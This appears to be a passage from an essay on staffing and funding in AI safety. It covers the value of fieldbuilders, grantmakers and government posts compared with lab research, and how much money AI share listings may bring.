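Compared with choosing the better junior, filling an empty operations post is worth 20 times as much in this example, and choosing the better of two operations heads is worth four times as much. But a bad operations head who makes all 20 researchers a tenth less productive loses the organisation 10 units, which is a good reason to take more care in filling this post.

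Real employers don't have such numbers. If the employer in this example has overestimated the junior's output by one unit, the junior is worse than the runner-up, and few interviews are accurate enough to detect such an error. It may be easier to make supervision more efficient. If the junior needed only a tenth of the supervisor's time, the organisation would gain another unit, twice what it gained by picking the better candidate.

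### Would some researchers do more good as fieldbuilders?

Fieldbuilders also have most of their effect through other people. Bergal works on Coefficient Giving's fieldbuilding team, which has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In March 2026 she argued that many of the latest hires at organisations such as METR, Redwood Research, GovAI and Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by founding a fieldbuilding organisation or joining one early.

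Bergal's argument starts with two equally talented friends. If one spends a little time persuading the other to work on AI safety for life, the field gets nearly twice as much from the persuader as it would have otherwise. The argument holds only if people can reliably change each other's careers, so most of her evidence is about whether they can.

In 2023 her team surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any. Of the 329 people in the results, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were the most common answer, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%.

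Bergal notes that the sample may not be representative. Her team found some respondents through fieldbuilding organisations, and people answering a funder's survey may think first of things the funder supports. The answers also mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022. The survey covered people in or near the field, so it can't show how many others went to the same student groups and then did something else.

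An important influence may also have changed little. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient, guesses that knowing people in Oxford who thought about AI safety sped her up by about six months. 80 people sped up by six months each would add one 40-year career in total. Neel Nanda, by contrast, nearly took a job at a trading firm before going into AI safety. If a fifth of the people who named a funded programme would otherwise have stayed out of the field, the programmes account for about 40 of the 329 careers. That would still be a good result, but the one-fifth figure is a guess.

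Returns may also have fallen since 2022. MATS now rejects about 95% of its applicants, so another student group would mostly produce more rejected applicants unless its members were better than the people who get in now. Bergal would like to see retreats for university students and programmes for mid-career professionals. The mid-career programmes seem a better answer to the field's shortages, because those professionals are scarcer. She says that in 2021 she thought her team's work was several times, perhaps ten times, as valuable as technical grantmaking, but that technical opportunities have improved a lot since.

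Not every good researcher can do this work. Buck Shlegeris told Bergal that he did not know how many of the people she had in mind could found such an organisation, but that those who could should strongly consider it. Bergal admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. The supporters she quotes all worked for Coefficient or Redwood, which Coefficient funds.

Some readers objected that new recruits will arrive too late if AI soon overtakes people at research. The table compares a researcher with a fieldbuilder who recruits equally good people, none of whom would have joined otherwise. Each recruit joins at the end of a year and then needs a year of training.

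| Years until AI takes over the work | Years of work from one researcher | From a fieldbuilder with one recruit a year | From a fieldbuilder with two recruits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 36 | 72 |

With one recruit a year, the fieldbuilder comes out ahead if there are about five years left. With three years left, even two recruits a year aren't enough. The table ignores the time supervisors spend on recruits, and counting that time would make fieldbuilding look worse. Bergal replies that many recruits start doing useful work in less than a year, and accepts the objection mainly for programmes aimed at school pupils. If recruits do start that quickly, the fieldbuilder with two recruits a year does better than the table suggests.

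Another reader thought fieldbuilding had probably done great harm, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew partly out of earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk. Bergal answered that anyone who blames fieldbuilding for the companies should also credit it with the movement of people worried about catastrophe. She also thinks one more programme would hardly speed up an industry that already has so much money.

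Many researchers may fear that fieldbuilding isn't a real career. One reader suggested that Coefficient insure them by promising $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years to anyone who tries fieldbuilding, fails and can't find another decent job. If one person in four needed $4,000 a month for six months, the insurance would cost an average of $6,000 for each person who tried.

### Should lab researchers move to governments and non-profits?

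Geoffrey Irving makes a similar argument about safety researchers at frontier labs. He worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute before co-founding Resolution, a non-profit that works on aligning superintelligence. In a June 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Reed asked him whether people who care about safety are wrong to work at the labs rather than in government.

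Irving said that another safety researcher adds less at a lab than in a government or a non-profit, because the labs already have many. Government staff also work closely with national security and policy officials, and other governments listen to them. When he worked at a government institute, foreign officials took research by METR and Apollo more seriously if the institute presented it alongside its own.

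He expects researchers to object that nobody else is pursuing their agenda. He advises them to "blur your self-image a bit" and think of themselves as safety researchers with broad knowledge, whose work the lab would partly continue without them. He adds that it would probably be bad if they all left at once.

His argument depends on who fills the empty post. Suppose a researcher produces 10 units of value at a lab and would produce 6 in government, and the lab can find a replacement who produces 9. The field gains 5 from the move if the replacement was doing nothing for AI safety before, but gains nothing if the replacement left a non-profit where they produced 5.

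People can also move to government only if it has posts open. The US testing centre had no vacancies at the end of September, and the EU AI Office has grown slowly. Irving himself thinks superintelligence could arrive in two to three years, which would leave little time for a move to make a difference.

Scott Alexander's defence of staying at the labs is mainly an argument against emptying their alignment teams, so it is compatible with Irving's advice to move a few people. Joe Carlsmith's belief that he can do his work only inside Anthropic is a better reply to Irving, but it applies only to people who are as hard to replace as Carlsmith thinks he is. Irving would gain if people took his advice, because he runs a new non-profit that needs researchers.

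### A few dozen grantmakers

Many of these moves need a grant. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. He calls this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. He gets 70 to 90 if he includes programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs. If the smaller group directs $1 billion in 2026, each person in it is responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average.

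Most of that money comes through Coefficient Giving. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Coefficient gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned to give more than $1 billion in 2026. All donors gave about $9 million in 2017. Coefficient also funds MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which have produced much of the evidence about whom the field needs. If Coefficient's staff misjudge what the field needs, few others have the money or the independence to correct them.

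Grantmakers rarely calculate the value of an AI safety grant. 80,000 Hours reports that they mostly use rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They use calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference. Applicants have reasons to exaggerate, so grantmakers also talk to people who have worked closely with the applicants. Some grantmakers promise more money if a project reaches certain milestones.

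Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that the field badly needs more grantmakers. He expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, he writes, the money usually goes unspent for another year.

Most of the $30 million would be spent eventually even without the grantmaker, so the grantmaker's marginal value is less than the full amount. If a year's delay makes the money a fifth less useful, hiring the grantmaker is worth about $6 million. That is still far more than a salary, but it assumes that nobody else would have funded the same projects in the meantime.

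Alexander doubted that the money has to wait. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people (Alexander has been one) to look into projects for a month or two and then gives away millions of dollars. He couldn't see how that fund could do good work this way while Coefficient was desperate for grantmakers.

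Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want to depend less on Coefficient, others would spend extra money on things below Coefficient's standard, and some are waiting for his staff to review them. He also expects new grantmakers to spend much of their time on what he calls active grantmaking, which means looking for important work that nobody is doing, designing a project and finding someone to run it. This takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications.

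Marcus Abramovitch assumed that there were 50 grantmakers and about 1,400 people working on AI safety, or 28 people for each grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker looks after about three organisations, which doesn't sound like too much work. A Coefficient grantmaker thought that the field was probably larger, and that it was better to count everyone who could work in it if they had funding. Abramovitch was not convinced, and thought that having plenty of money and few good projects might be a reason for grantmakers to run projects themselves.

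Aaron Scher thought the decisive question was whether active grantmaking works, and wanted much more evidence that it does. Hazell offers some successes, including a student side project that became MATS, to which Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $250,000 in 2019. But a funder that makes hundreds of grants will have some successes, and many of Hazell's best examples are confidential. A fairer test would compare all the projects that grantmakers initiated with all those that came to them as applications.

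Suitable founders may be scarcer than grantmakers. lukeprog (2025) wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. In 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start ambitious projects. If few good founders come forward, additional grantmakers will mostly compete to fund the same ones.

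In May, Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient had extended its deadline for job applications because it had received too few. A rejected applicant later posted an email saying that more than 1,500 people had applied. Muehlhauser says Coefficient often hires fewer people in a round than it wanted, because it doesn't hire anyone below its standard and managers have little time. *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* says Coefficient was willing to lower this standard slightly, but feared "diffuse long-term negative effects" from lowering it a lot. The post concedes that this may be the wrong choice.

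The choice looks hard to defend if the money really sits unused. On the assumptions above, a grantmaker half as good as the ones Coefficient wants would still be worth about $3 million in the first year, unless they made harmful grants or took up a lot of a manager's time. To limit both risks, Peter Slattery suggested that Coefficient let a wider group of people make very small grants, then give larger budgets to those who choose well. This would test people on the work itself, though it might take years to find out which grants had been good.

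### How much money is coming?

The need for grantmakers depends on how much money the field will have. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI had listed their shares. That is four or five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending. Anthropic has since listed its shares. 80,000 Hours cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation.

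Both figures cover all causes. If 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would get another $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient planned to give in 2026. If each grantmaker spent $30 million a year, the field would need 67 more of them, which would at least double the number Hazell counted.

The new donors could spend more quickly by relying on other people's judgement. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that has completed its first round, lets donors follow evaluators with good track records and share the cost of each grant. But fast giving has gone wrong before. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, suspects that the field is returning to the freewheeling grants of 2022, when the Future Fund let many individuals give away its money. The fund was backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November.

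The money may also disappear if the value of AI companies crashes. Chen put that risk, and how much the field's funders would lose, first in a list of open questions for a meeting on AI safety strategy in October 2026. One commenter pointed out that AI systems are now better than people at forecasting, so funders could ask them for the odds.

A forecast of a crash would not tell funders whom to hire. After a crash, AI systems would probably be further from improving themselves without human help, which would leave more time to train juniors. One commenter asked whether Chinese development would stall too, and Chen thought it probably would. But Chen also said that a company's value might fall because a government had shut it down in favour of a rival, in which case AI progress might not slow at all. The field would then have less money and no extra time to train juniors.

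An organisation that is unsure of its future income can offer fixed-term contracts and keep more money in reserve. But short contracts put off experienced managers with secure jobs elsewhere, and these are the people the organisation finds hardest to hire.
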